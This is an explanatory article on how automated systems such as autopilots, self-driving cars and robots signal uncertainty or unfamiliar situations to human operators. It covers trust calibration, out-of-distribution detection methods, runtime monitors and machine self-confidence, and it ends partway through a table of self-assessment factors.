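# Uncertainty displays for operators of automated systems: how a machine signals doubt or an unfamiliar situation

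## What an operator needs to know about a machine's uncertainty

An uncertainty display is any signal an automated system gives the person responsible for it to show how far to rely on its output or ability at that moment. It is meant to get people to use the system where it works and step in where it does not. Examples include a percentage beside a recommendation, a coloured bar on a car's dashboard, a chime that means the driver must take the wheel, and a question that a driverless taxi sends to an assistant in a distant office. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined such signals in cockpits, cars and control rooms.

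An operator supervises an automated system and may have to step in or answer its questions. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this job is harder than it looks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, who mostly watches for rare faults and then deals with them. Experiments going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The skills needed to deal with a fault also decay through disuse. People who run a plant by hand keep track of its current state, and some used to arrive in the control room up to half an hour early to learn it. An operator who must act at once after a long quiet stretch lacks that knowledge, and needs more skill than usual because something has usually gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful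 systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Machines can make this worse by coping quietly. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the loss until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled into a dive of 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman asks the reader to imagine a first officer at the controls instead, who would probably have remarked aloud that the plane needed more and more correction. The information was in the cockpit all along, since autopilots of that kind move the same control wheel that the pilots hold, but nothing drew the crew's attention to it. (A human partner is no guarantee either. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains feigned a subtle incapacitation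 during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.)

### Four different messages

Norman's first officer reports only that the corrections are growing. A display could report several things as uncertainty, and they call for different responses. In an invented example, an airliner is about to land on autopilot in a crosswind, a wind that blows across the runway. Engineers built the autopilot from records of thousands of landings, none of them in a crosswind above 20 knots. Based on simulations, the manufacturer later approved automatic landings in crosswinds up to 25 knots. The crosswind is now about 23 knots, stronger than any in the records.

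The display might report *noisy measurements*, such as successive wind readings that jump between 19 and 27 knots. Some of that scatter comes from the sensor and some from real gusts. Statisticians use the term aleatoric uncertainty for variability that more data cannot remove. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) illustrates it with a die, since even someone who understands dice perfectly cannot predict the next throw. The pilot's sensible response is to ask the tower for its own reading, wait a little if fuel allows, and keep a wider margin.

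The display might instead report *missing knowledge*. The wind is a steady 23 knots and the sensors agree, but the autopilot's training included no landing like this one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) traces to limits in a model's knowledge, such as too little training data. Another wind reading would not reduce it. The pilot has reason to discount whatever the autopilot predicts about the landing, even if the prediction is reassuring, because the autopilot can give a decisive output for an unfamiliar input. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used a skin-cancer classifier that gave one image a melanoma score of 98 out of 100. A second figure, for how closely the image resembled the classifier's training data, was 11. This figure is a kind of novelty score, which measures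 how far the current input is from the training data.

A third possibility is that the flight is *outside the operating domain*, the conditions in which the makers declare that a system is meant to work. In a steady wind of 27 knots, the pilot may not use automatic landing, even if the autopilot could have managed it. The system only has to estimate the wind to give this message. Being outside the domain is different from lacking data, since a wind of 23 knots is inside the domain but beyond the data.

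Finally, the display might report *probable failure*, meaning that the flight computer projects a touchdown beyond the runway's edge. The pilot should break off the landing and climb away immediately, and can look for the cause afterwards. This message does not depend on unusual weather, since a jammed rudder can trigger it even in a 10-knot wind, in the most familiar part of the records.

A single lamp marked "low confidence" would merge all four and leave the pilot unsure whether to call the tower, fly by hand or give up the approach. It might also suggest a fault where there is none, since, as *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) points out for autonomous vehicles, uncertainty does not imply a malfunction. One way around the problem is a blanket rule of caution. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) advises plant operators to trigger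 a safety barrier when an estimate is highly uncertain. This rule makes sense where stopping has few drawbacks, but Bainbridge had already noted that nobody can simply shut down an aircraft in flight. A pilot who breaks off the landing burns fuel and may meet the same wind again twenty minutes later.

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs about two scenarios in which a prescribing system passed on a case. In one, the case itself was ambiguous. In the other, the system had seen too few similar patients. About 60% of the clinicians said the two needed fundamentally different approaches. For the ambiguous case, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the system to withhold any recommendation. For the unfamiliar case, the figures were 37% and 47%. Preferences shifted in the direction that theory recommends,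 though fewer than half of the clinicians wanted the recommendation withheld even when the system had little to base it on. These are stated preferences, mostly from one hospital system, and a prescriber has far more time to think than a pilot on final approach.

### Trust and reliance

How a pilot responds to these messages depends partly on how far the pilot already trusts the autopilot. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, shown in whether the pilot leaves the autopilot on or switches it off. Over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse, is using automation where it should not be used. They give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system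 malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Under-reliance, or disuse, is rejecting automation that would have done the job, as some paper-mill operators did with their automatic controllers.

Lee and See attribute both errors partly to a mismatch between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust calibration is the match between the two, and they describe it in three parts.

- *Calibration* in the narrow sense concerns the level of trust. A pilot who lets the autopilot land in any wind trusts it too much, and one who never lets it land trusts it too little.
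- *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the autopilot is nearly perfect at 5 knots, good at 15 and doubtful at 23. A pilot whose trust slips only from "complete" to "almost complete" across that range has poor resolution.
- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function and a particular moment. Trusting the autopilot to hold altitude need not mean trusting it to land, and trusting it to land this morning need not carry over to this evening's wind.

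Poor specificity can lead operators to trust a function too much or too little. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) cites a theory that people merge their trust across several aids. One unreliable function in a car may then lead the driver to stop using others that work well.

An uncertainty display probably adds most by helping operators distinguish between levels of machine reliability and judge how reliable the machine is at a given moment. Training and long experience can teach a pilot how good the autopilot is on average, but not how well it will handle a crosswind it has never encountered.

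Lee and See also list three kinds of information on which people base trust: what the automation achieves (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). The messages from the landing cover all three. The message about probable failure concerns performance. The one about missing knowledge concerns process, because the autopilot's methods may not suit the situation. The one about the operating domain concerns purpose. A display that showed only a success percentage would cover only performance.

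### Trust calibration is not calibrated confidence

Engineers also use the word calibration to describe a machine's confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that it is right or will succeed. Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency, so that about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out right. A machine's confidence can be calibrated even when the operator's trust in the machine is much too high or too low.

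Suppose an autopilot, left alone, would land safely on 80 of 100 windy approaches and fail on the other 20. If its display shows "80%" every time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a pilot who takes 80% to mean "fine" and never steps in trusts the autopilot too much and suffers all 20 failures. If the display shows "99%" every time, its confidence is too high, but a pilot who has learned to read 99% as roughly 80% has well-calibrated trust.

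Showing 80% on every approach also doesn't help the pilot tell which approaches are likely to fail. A better display could show 95% on 80 of the 100 approaches, of which 76 would succeed, and 20% on the other 20, of which 4 would succeed. This display is as well calibrated as the first, but a pilot who takes over whenever it shows 20% avoids 16 of the 20 failures and intervenes unnecessarily four times.

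Real systems often fall short of either display. Citing earlier tests, LaRocco and colleagues describe neural networks as systematically miscalibrated and language models in particular as overconfident.

### How researchers measure trust calibration

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants rated twelve statements from 1 to 7 after each task, including that the system is dependable, that it is deceptive, and that they can trust it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports good results for the standard twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale and for a three-item version. Scores on both change when experimenters change how trustworthy a system is, and scores on the short version predict people's intention to rely on it. The scores alone don't show whether people's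 trust is well calibrated. To measure that, researchers must compare them with what the system can do, as Ventura and colleagues did when they compared 418 people's ratings with the classifier's accuracy on the cases each of them saw.

Gaze is a second source of evidence about trust. Eye trackers record how often and how long an operator looks at the road or the instruments, on the assumption that people check less on what they trust more. This measure needs care because a bored pilot also looks away, as Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention suggests. Takeover behaviour, which includes whether the operator takes control, how soon, and how well the next few seconds go, is closer to the outcome that matters.

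Researchers can count how often people accept a machine's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that did this. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. By these definitions, the pilot with the better display over-relies on 4 of 20 bad approaches and under-relies on 4 of 80 good ones. The pilot who never steps in over-relies on all 20 bad approaches and under-relies on none of the 80 good ones.

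Counting how often people agree with a machine doesn't show why they agreed, since they may have reached the same answer alone. In most of the 22 studies, participants therefore make one decision before seeing the advice and another after it. Researchers can then identify who switched from a wrong answer to right advice and who kept a right answer despite wrong advice. This design doesn't suit an autopilot well, because an autopilot acts without offering advice, and the pilot accepts its actions by doing nothing. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, so their results may reveal little about trained crews.

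The measures often disagree, partly because people's attitudes don't always match their behaviour. Lee and See observe that a pilot may trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis add the reverse case, in which people distrust a system but have to rely on it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) concludes from earlier work that self-reported trust does not reliably predict what people do. Lee and See also report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. Using the scale to identify careless monitors would therefore have singled out the wrong people.

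Questionnaires may also fail to separate the things they ask about. Ventura and colleagues asked participants, case by case, about their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Participants hardly distinguished the three, and their judgements did not become better calibrated over 15 cases. This matters because much of the evidence is self-reported. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in humanlike agents, 46 studies relied on self-report alone and 7 used objective measures.

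Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration presupposes that someone can say which output was correct, that the standard of trustworthiness stays the same, and that the problem is fixed in advance. They accept that the idea suits well-defined problems, and supervising an autopilot is close to the setting it came from. Their objection has little force on an ordinary landing but more in an unfamiliar crosswind, where the pilot's real choice may be between landing, waiting and flying to another airport, and whether the pilot trusts the autopilot appropriately is only part of the decision. In addition, when the pilot takes over, nobody learns whether the autopilot would have coped, so outside a simulator a needless intervention and a life-saving one can look the same.

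### From estimate to action

The importance of the display depends on the operator's duties. For cars, the usual scale of automation is that of the standards body SAE International, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible. At level 3, the car does all the driving within its operating domain. The driver may look away but must resume driving when the car signals a takeover request. At level 4, the car does all the driving within its domain and brings itself to a safe state without help, so there may be no driver. It may still request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer.

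At every level, and in the cockpit, a warning passes through the same five steps. First, the autopilot makes an *estimate*, computing, say, that 23 knots lies far from its records. Second, it makes a *decision to alert*, using a rule that balances the harm of a false alarm (an alert with no problem behind it) against the harm of a miss (a problem with no alert). Third, the *display* gives the alert a form, such as a number, a colour, a sound or a sentence. The fourth step is the *reading*, in which the pilot takes the alert to mean one of the four messages, perhaps the wrong one. The fifth is the *action*, in which the pilot flies by hand, breaks off the landing or leaves the autopilot on. A failure at any step can make the earlier steps useless. Norman gives an example from another flight, on which fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot was holding the aircraft level. The control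 wheel had visibly turned to one side, but neither pilot noticed until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading.

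## How a machine detects that a situation is unfamiliar

In the crosswind example, the autopilot can detect that 23 knots is new by comparing it with the strongest wind in its records. Camera images are harder to judge. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values, and no two photographs share all of them, so every image is new in a trivial sense. A detector therefore needs a rule for which differences matter. Engineers call this problem out-of-distribution detection, where the distribution is the range and mix of cases in the training data. Their methods differ mainly in whether they compare the conditions outside, the readings of several sensors, a neural network's output, or the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce that output.

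### Written limits and cross-checks

The simplest method is to define the operating domain as a list of ranges and have software report whether each reading is within its range. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used such a list for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with no more than 10 degrees of roll, and within set ranges for pitch, yaw and sideways position. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) proposes checking the altitude, speed and location limits of unmanned aircraft in the same way. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft, describes how it built a monitor based on written specifications into its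 own aircraft.

An alert from a rule-based monitor can name the limit that the aircraft has broken, so the pilot doesn't have to work out what is unusual. Engineers can also verify the rules, which makes this kind of monitor the easiest to certify.

A list of limits covers only what somebody thought of and what the sensors can measure. Dario and colleagues also required clear daylight and no fog, but the records that came with their images contained no weather data, so their monitor checked only the geometry. They also point out that a complete list would need much of the full task specification, and engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write that specification.

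A machine can check its measurements against each other if it has more than the task requires. A satellite navigation receiver does this by testing whether a single position fits all the signals. If none does, at least one signal is wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this technique to a network that locates points on a runway. Four runway corners, for example, give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The software finds the position and orientation that fit best, measures how far the detected corners lie from where they should appear in the image, and rejects the result if the misfit is large.

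Errors that agree with one another will pass this test. A network could pick out the neighbouring runway, for example, and return four consistent corners for it. Parallel runways are common enough for this to matter. In the dataset used in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), about 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, and the researchers had to paint a coloured mark on each of those images to show the network which runway to find.

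### Why a network's own confidence is not enough

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes already produces what looks like a novelty signal. It gives each class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, the percentages depend only on the gap between the scores: a gap of 0 gives each class 50%, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class 88%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the highest percentage tends to be larger for correct answers than for wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs, and proposed it as a simple way to detect wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs.

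A network can be highly confident about a situation that was absent from its training data, as an invented example shows. A small network classifies runways as dry or wet by their brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. In the training images, wet runways have a brightness of about 30 and dry ones about 70. The network learns to subtract 50 from the brightness and divide by 10 to get the "dry" score minus the "wet" score. It therefore classifies a typical dry runway as dry with 88% confidence, and a typical wet one as wet with 88%. When snow raises the brightness to 150, the difference between the scores is 10, and the network reports a dry runway with 99.995% confidence. Snow is on the "dry" side of the boundary, and much further from it than any dry runway in the training images. Softmax, the function that converts the scores to confidences, divides the whole 100% between the two classes,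 so the network cannot assign any of it to "neither".

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is a general property of a very common type of network, built from units called ReLUs that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes in proportion to the change in the input. When all the values of almost any input are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same rates, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network,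 the gap between the top score and the rest widens without limit, and confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data.

Adjusting the percentages afterwards doesn't help. One common correction divides all scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 would reduce the gap for the snow to 5, which still gives 99.3% confidence. Confidence for an ordinary dry runway would fall to 73%, so the snow would still look like the safer case.

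The proof assumes that inputs can grow without bound, and the brightness of a real image stops at a maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover cameras. Hein and colleagues nevertheless treat the problem as a practical one for images, and tried to reduce it by training networks to give even odds on images of random noise. Confidence then fell on the noise and on unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. Their method requires engineers to choose a stand-in for the unfamiliar in advance, and noise doesn't resemble snow. (Some other networks lack the flaw. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so the classes end up with roughly equal percentages.)

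Low confidence is also a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier gives 50% for an image halfway between wet and dry even if its training data contained hundreds like it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty wrongly treat high uncertainty as unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data do not remove the confusion.

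### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several networks and compare their answers. In deep ensembles, a method from 2016, the networks share one design but start from different random values. Suppose five such networks predict how far an airliner will drift sideways as it lands. At 15 knots of crosswind, where there are many records to learn from, their answers are all close to 2 metres. At 23 knots, where the records constrain the networks less, the answers are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 metres. The average, 4 metres, is the prediction, and the standard deviation, about 3 metres, serves as the novelty score. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

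Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. A more serious problem is that agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence that a situation is familiar, because the networks share their training data and can share its gaps. Five networks that learned wet and dry runways from the same images would probably all classify a snow-covered runway as dry. Valentin and colleagues note that in landing systems, an ensemble may show no disagreement on an input even though the network has failed to pick up the features it needs. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles helped correct confidence on familiar inputs but did not detect unfamiliar ones.

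### Distance from the training data

A detector can measure how far an input lies from the training data, without using the network's answer. In a simple version, Dario and colleagues computed four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the image is) and flagged any image with a property in the extreme tails of the training images, such as the outermost 1%. The method is quick and transparent, but because it checks each property separately, it can miss an image whose four values are each ordinary but never occurred together in training.

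The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. It measures how far a set of readings lies from the average of the training data, after allowing for how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. For a list of readings x, an average μ and a table Σ of the variances and covariances, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With two readings, the formula becomes simple. Let a and b be the number of standard deviations by which each reading lies above its average, and r the correlation between them. Then

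D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

In level flight, more engine power normally means more airspeed. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², measures how far a pair of readings lies from normal, taking that correlation into account. For readings that are a and b standard deviations from their averages, D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. If both readings are 2 standard deviations high, D² is 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2. If airspeed is 2 standard deviations high and power is 2 low, D² is 15.2 / 0.19, or 80. When the readings follow a bell curve, 99% of normal flight has a D² below 9.2. The first pair is unremarkable, since about 12% of normal flight lies at least that far out, but the second is far beyond the 99% limit.

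A combination of readings can be unfamiliar even when each reading looks ordinary alone. About one normal reading in 22 lies 2 or more standard deviations from its average, so an airspeed or power reading that far out is not alarming by itself. But when airspeed is 2 standard deviations above average, power should be about 1.8 above, give or take 0.44. A power reading 2 above average is well within that range, while a reading 2 below misses the expected value by almost nine times the usual scatter. The aircraft may be diving, or a sensor may be faulty, as when Air France 447 lost reliable airspeed readings in 2009, and the size of the mismatch doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

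In *Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance*, Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka apply the measure to unmanned vehicles. They note that a remote operator cannot physically feel a fault, as a person on board might, and that greater autonomy makes close monitoring even harder.

For images, a distance between raw pixels means little, so engineers measure it between features, the internal numbers that a network computes from the image. Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with the Mahalanobis distance. The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds share the same shape, but real networks often break this assumption. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the method's performance varied greatly between networks and traced this to large differences in the overall size of the feature vectors. Rescaling every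 vector to the same length improved results consistently across 44 models. Li and colleagues object that a large distance between features isn't the same as unfamiliarity, a problem that rescaling doesn't solve. Features capture what helped with the original task. If a network learned to ignore the colour of the sky, a sky full of volcanic ash might hardly change its features.

Two recent variants check the features more directly. Dario and colleagues used a box monitor, which groups the features from correct detections, defines a box for each group by its lowest and highest values, and flags any input that lies outside every box. Valentin and colleagues broke their landing network's features down into 512 recurring patterns and trained a detector to check which were present. The detector needed only 34 of them to tell images that contained the runway from images that did not. Its AUROC,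 the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, was 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The test was easy because the researchers made the bad images by cropping out the runway, and a missing runway is much easier to detect than an unusual one. The work responds to guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, which recommends monitoring the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation during operation.

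### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on normal data, so it rebuilds such data well, and they use the difference between the original and the rebuilt version as a novelty score. Richter and Roy (2017) applied this method to a camera-guided robot in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. In familiar surroundings, the robot followed its neural network and drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline. In unfamiliar ones, it returned to the cautious behaviour and collected new training data.

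Detectors can also check for unfamiliar situations before they occur. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a system for autonomous ships that predicts the vessel's next state and uses an autoencoder to check whether that state would be unfamiliar. This could give an operator time to prepare, if the prediction remains accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

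An autoencoder may reconstruct an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one poorly. If it has learned to copy edges and smooth surfaces, it may copy a strange object made of them just as well, yet make errors on a cluttered but normal scene. Li and colleagues find that related methods, which model the training data directly and need no classifier, also have fundamental limitations.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, gave one network fixed random weights and trained a second to reproduce its outputs on inputs from successful runs. The second network matches the first on similar inputs and diverges on others, so the mismatch between them measures how unfamiliar an input is. The paper cites earlier work in which this technique outperformed both ensembles and dropout.

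A machine can also detect an unfamiliar situation by tracking its prediction errors over time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a detector that compares a car's forecasts of where other road users will go with where they actually went, and looks for a change in the pattern of errors. The detector can react only after some forecasts have been wrong, and a stricter limit on false alarms means a longer delay.

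### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

All these scores measure how unusual an input is, but none directly measures how likely the system is to fail. When a carmaker introduces a new paint colour, cars in that colour may score high, although a self-driving car detects and avoids them as well as any others. A street of parked vans may score low because the training data contains many such streets, even if a child is about to run out from behind one of the vans.

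Dario and colleagues tested monitors for a runway detector that made an error on 20% of 2,212 simulated images, which showed 79 runways absent from its training data. The monitor based on brightness and three other properties rejected 19% of the images. By their figures, the detector had erred on 21% of those, so rejecting images at random would have done almost as well. The box monitor, which uses the network's own features, rejected 11% of the images, and the detector had erred on 38% of those.

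The researchers then deliberately degraded the images. When they added light random noise, the first monitor rejected almost every image, though the runway detector was still right on 68% of them. Under a medium frosted-glass blur, the detector's errors rose to 39% of images, and the first monitor caught only about one error in six. The box monitor caught just 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. Dario and colleagues suggest that this is because it depends on the network that the noise has disturbed.

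For the pilot in the 23-knot crosswind, a high novelty score is a reason to discount the autopilot's track record and its confidence. It does not mean the landing will fail. The pilot also needs the machine's estimate of its chance of success, which is a separate quantity.

A low score removes only one reason for doubt, so the driver on the street of parked vans still has to look for children. A display that showed a low score as a green light could encourage over-reliance where the hazards are everyday ones.

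Most scores also don't show what caused them. When a reading crosses a written limit, the operator knows which limit it was, and when a check compares two readings, an engineer can see at once that airspeed and power disagree. But a distance computed from several hundred features gives the operator a single number, which doesn't show whether snow, paint or a dirty lens produced it.

### Tests on aircraft, cars and robots

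Tests of detectors from 2025 and 2026 differ in what counts as a detection. Some test whether a detector recognizes novelty, others whether it predicts failure or a change of control. *BATON* (2026), in the last group, uses recordings of everyday driving to test whether a model can predict, up to 3 seconds ahead, that control will pass between the driver and the automation.

| Test | Event to detect | Detected | False alarms | Warning time |
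|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues: written limits, image properties and box monitor together | errors on simulated landing images | 48% | 39% of correctly handled images | none (single images) |
| Cheng and colleagues: autoencoder, simulated junction | moments within 3 seconds before a crash | 23% | target of 5% of safe moments | median 3.7 seconds |
| Cheng and colleagues: collision predictor, same junction | the same | 65% | the same | median 2.8 seconds |
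| Römer and colleagues: alarm needs two signals | failed robot runs | 91% | 35% of successful runs | alarm after 30% of the maximum run time |
| Römer and colleagues: alarm needs either signal | failed robot runs | 100% | 95% of successful runs | alarm after 2% of the maximum run time |
| *BATON*: best results by type of handover | changes of control on real roads | 2% to 28% | 1 per hour of driving | median 2 to 3 seconds |

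The second and third rows come from *EvoEye* (2026), in which Cheng, Briand and Xie tested monitors on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. The autoencoder and the collision predictor both received the messages that pass between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules. The autoencoder learned only from crash-free driving, while the predictor, which the researchers designed themselves, also learned from crashes. On a simulated highway where other cars cut in, the autoencoder flagged 11% of the moments before a crash and the predictor flagged 49%. Cars cutting in are familiar events, and a crash can follow from small errors that build up across modules when no single input looks abnormal. The comparison favours the predictor in one respect, because its training and test crashes came from the same two kinds of traffic scene. An autoencoder needs no crashes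 to learn from, and it might work better in a new kind of scene, which this test did not include.

A 5% false-alarm target amounts to about one false reading every second, because these monitors produce 20 readings a second. In the highway test, an operator with either monitor would have heard an alarm on nearly every drive. The test had 75 drives of about 22 seconds each, and 25 ended in a crash. The published precision and recall imply that the autoencoder warned in 74 of the 75. The collision predictor warned in all 25 crash drives and in 42 of the 50 safe ones. Requiring three alarmed readings in a row reduced the number of safe drives with a warning to 39.

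Adding a second signal to a novelty score can make alarms more accurate. Römer and colleagues tested this on robots that had learned by imitation, using three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They created unfamiliar conditions by, for example, changing the size of blocks or twisting the rope. The first signal is the novelty score from the pair of networks. The second is how widely the robot's possible next actions vary when its control program generates many of them for the same scene. The system raises an alarm only when both signals stay high for a short period. Novelty alone scored 67% and the combination 78% on the average of two measures, the detection rate and the share of successful runs with no false alarm. A rival method, which measures distance from clusters of training features, avoided false alarms in only 24% of successful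 runs. The combination did best on the two real tasks, with 85% and 96%, though the researchers had only ten successful runs of each for setting the alarm limits.

The either-signal version of the same system never missed a failure, and it stopped 95% of the runs that would have succeeded.

*BATON* comes closest to an operator's experience because it counts false alarms per hour on real roads. At one false alarm per hour, a rate that a driver might accept, the best models predicted at most 28% of one type of handover and a far smaller share of the others. These low figures don't show that the models missed unfamiliar situations, because drivers change control for many reasons, including convenience.

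Tests on physical robots remain small. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a detection score of 0.84 on a real robot, where 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1.00. The detector learned from at most 11 failed attempts at a stove task and 14 at a cup task. These recordings also showed little of each failure because the operator stepped in early. Only 9% to 14% of the frames, about two seconds, showed the failure under way, compared with about 65% in simulation, where a failing attempt runs to its time limit.

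## How a machine estimates its own chance of succeeding

In January 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme to develop learning systems that keep assessing their own performance as conditions change and report the result in a form people can understand. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) quotes the programme's manager, Jiangying Zhou, who hoped for a machine that could tell its partner "I don't have a lot of experience in those conditions". She gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other has 99% accuracy but has done the task fewer than 100 times.

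The weight the passenger should give the 99% depends on its source. If it is a count, such as 98 correct answers in 99 attempts, the true rate is very probably above 94%, and the second car is the better choice. If the car's software calculated it from a simulation, fewer than 100 real attempts have tested the calculation.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a plan for three years of research and one of demonstrations. DARPA also asked its contractors for ways to check a self-assessment. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists four things to check: whether the assessment covers everything that affects competence, whether it correctly accounts for the effect of each factor, whether it predicts the level of competence accurately, and whether the machine then keeps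 to that level. DARPA's web page for the programme, *CAML*, now marks the work as complete and lists no results, but the funding helped pay for published methods, including the one Israelsen and colleagues describe.

### Confidence assigned in advance

Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes described the idea before the programme began, in *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* (2015). A competency boundary is the edge of the conditions in which a system can do its task to the required standard, and machine self-confidence is the system's assessment of its own ability to do so. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed describe the 2015 approach as a model of the system's sensing, planning and action, with a "Trust Annunciator Panel" that shows the result to the operator.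 Experts set the values on the panel by judging how well the system would handle each situation.

Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) point out in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that experts must assign a value in advance for every scenario the system could meet. The number of scenarios grows too fast for this to be practical. If ten conditions matter to an autopilot, such as crosswind, visibility and runway surface, and each has three levels, the experts face 59,049 combinations. They are also least able to give a sound value for an unfamiliar situation, which is where the pilot most needs one.

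### Five factors

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, replaces the experts' values with calculations the machine makes from its own planning. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate it with the example of a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. Roadside sensors help locate the gang. Before each trip, a human dispatcher who doesn't know how the software works decides whether to send the truck.

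The software treats the trip as a Markov decision process, a common way to describe a series of decisions with uncertain results. The model lists the possible states (where the truck and the gang are), the available actions (such as turning left or staying put), the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the points for each outcome. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 when it arrives. A solver program then searches for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

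Each of the five factors assesses a different part of this process.

| Factor | Question | What should lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Do the likely results meet the user's standard? | A tighter deadline, or a compulsory stop far from the destination |
| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough for this task? | Less computing, so the solver tries fewer possibilities |
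| Model and data validity | Does the machine's model match the real world? | A coarser model of movement through the road network |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Did the machine translate the user's wishes correctly? | Unclear instructions from the dispatcher |
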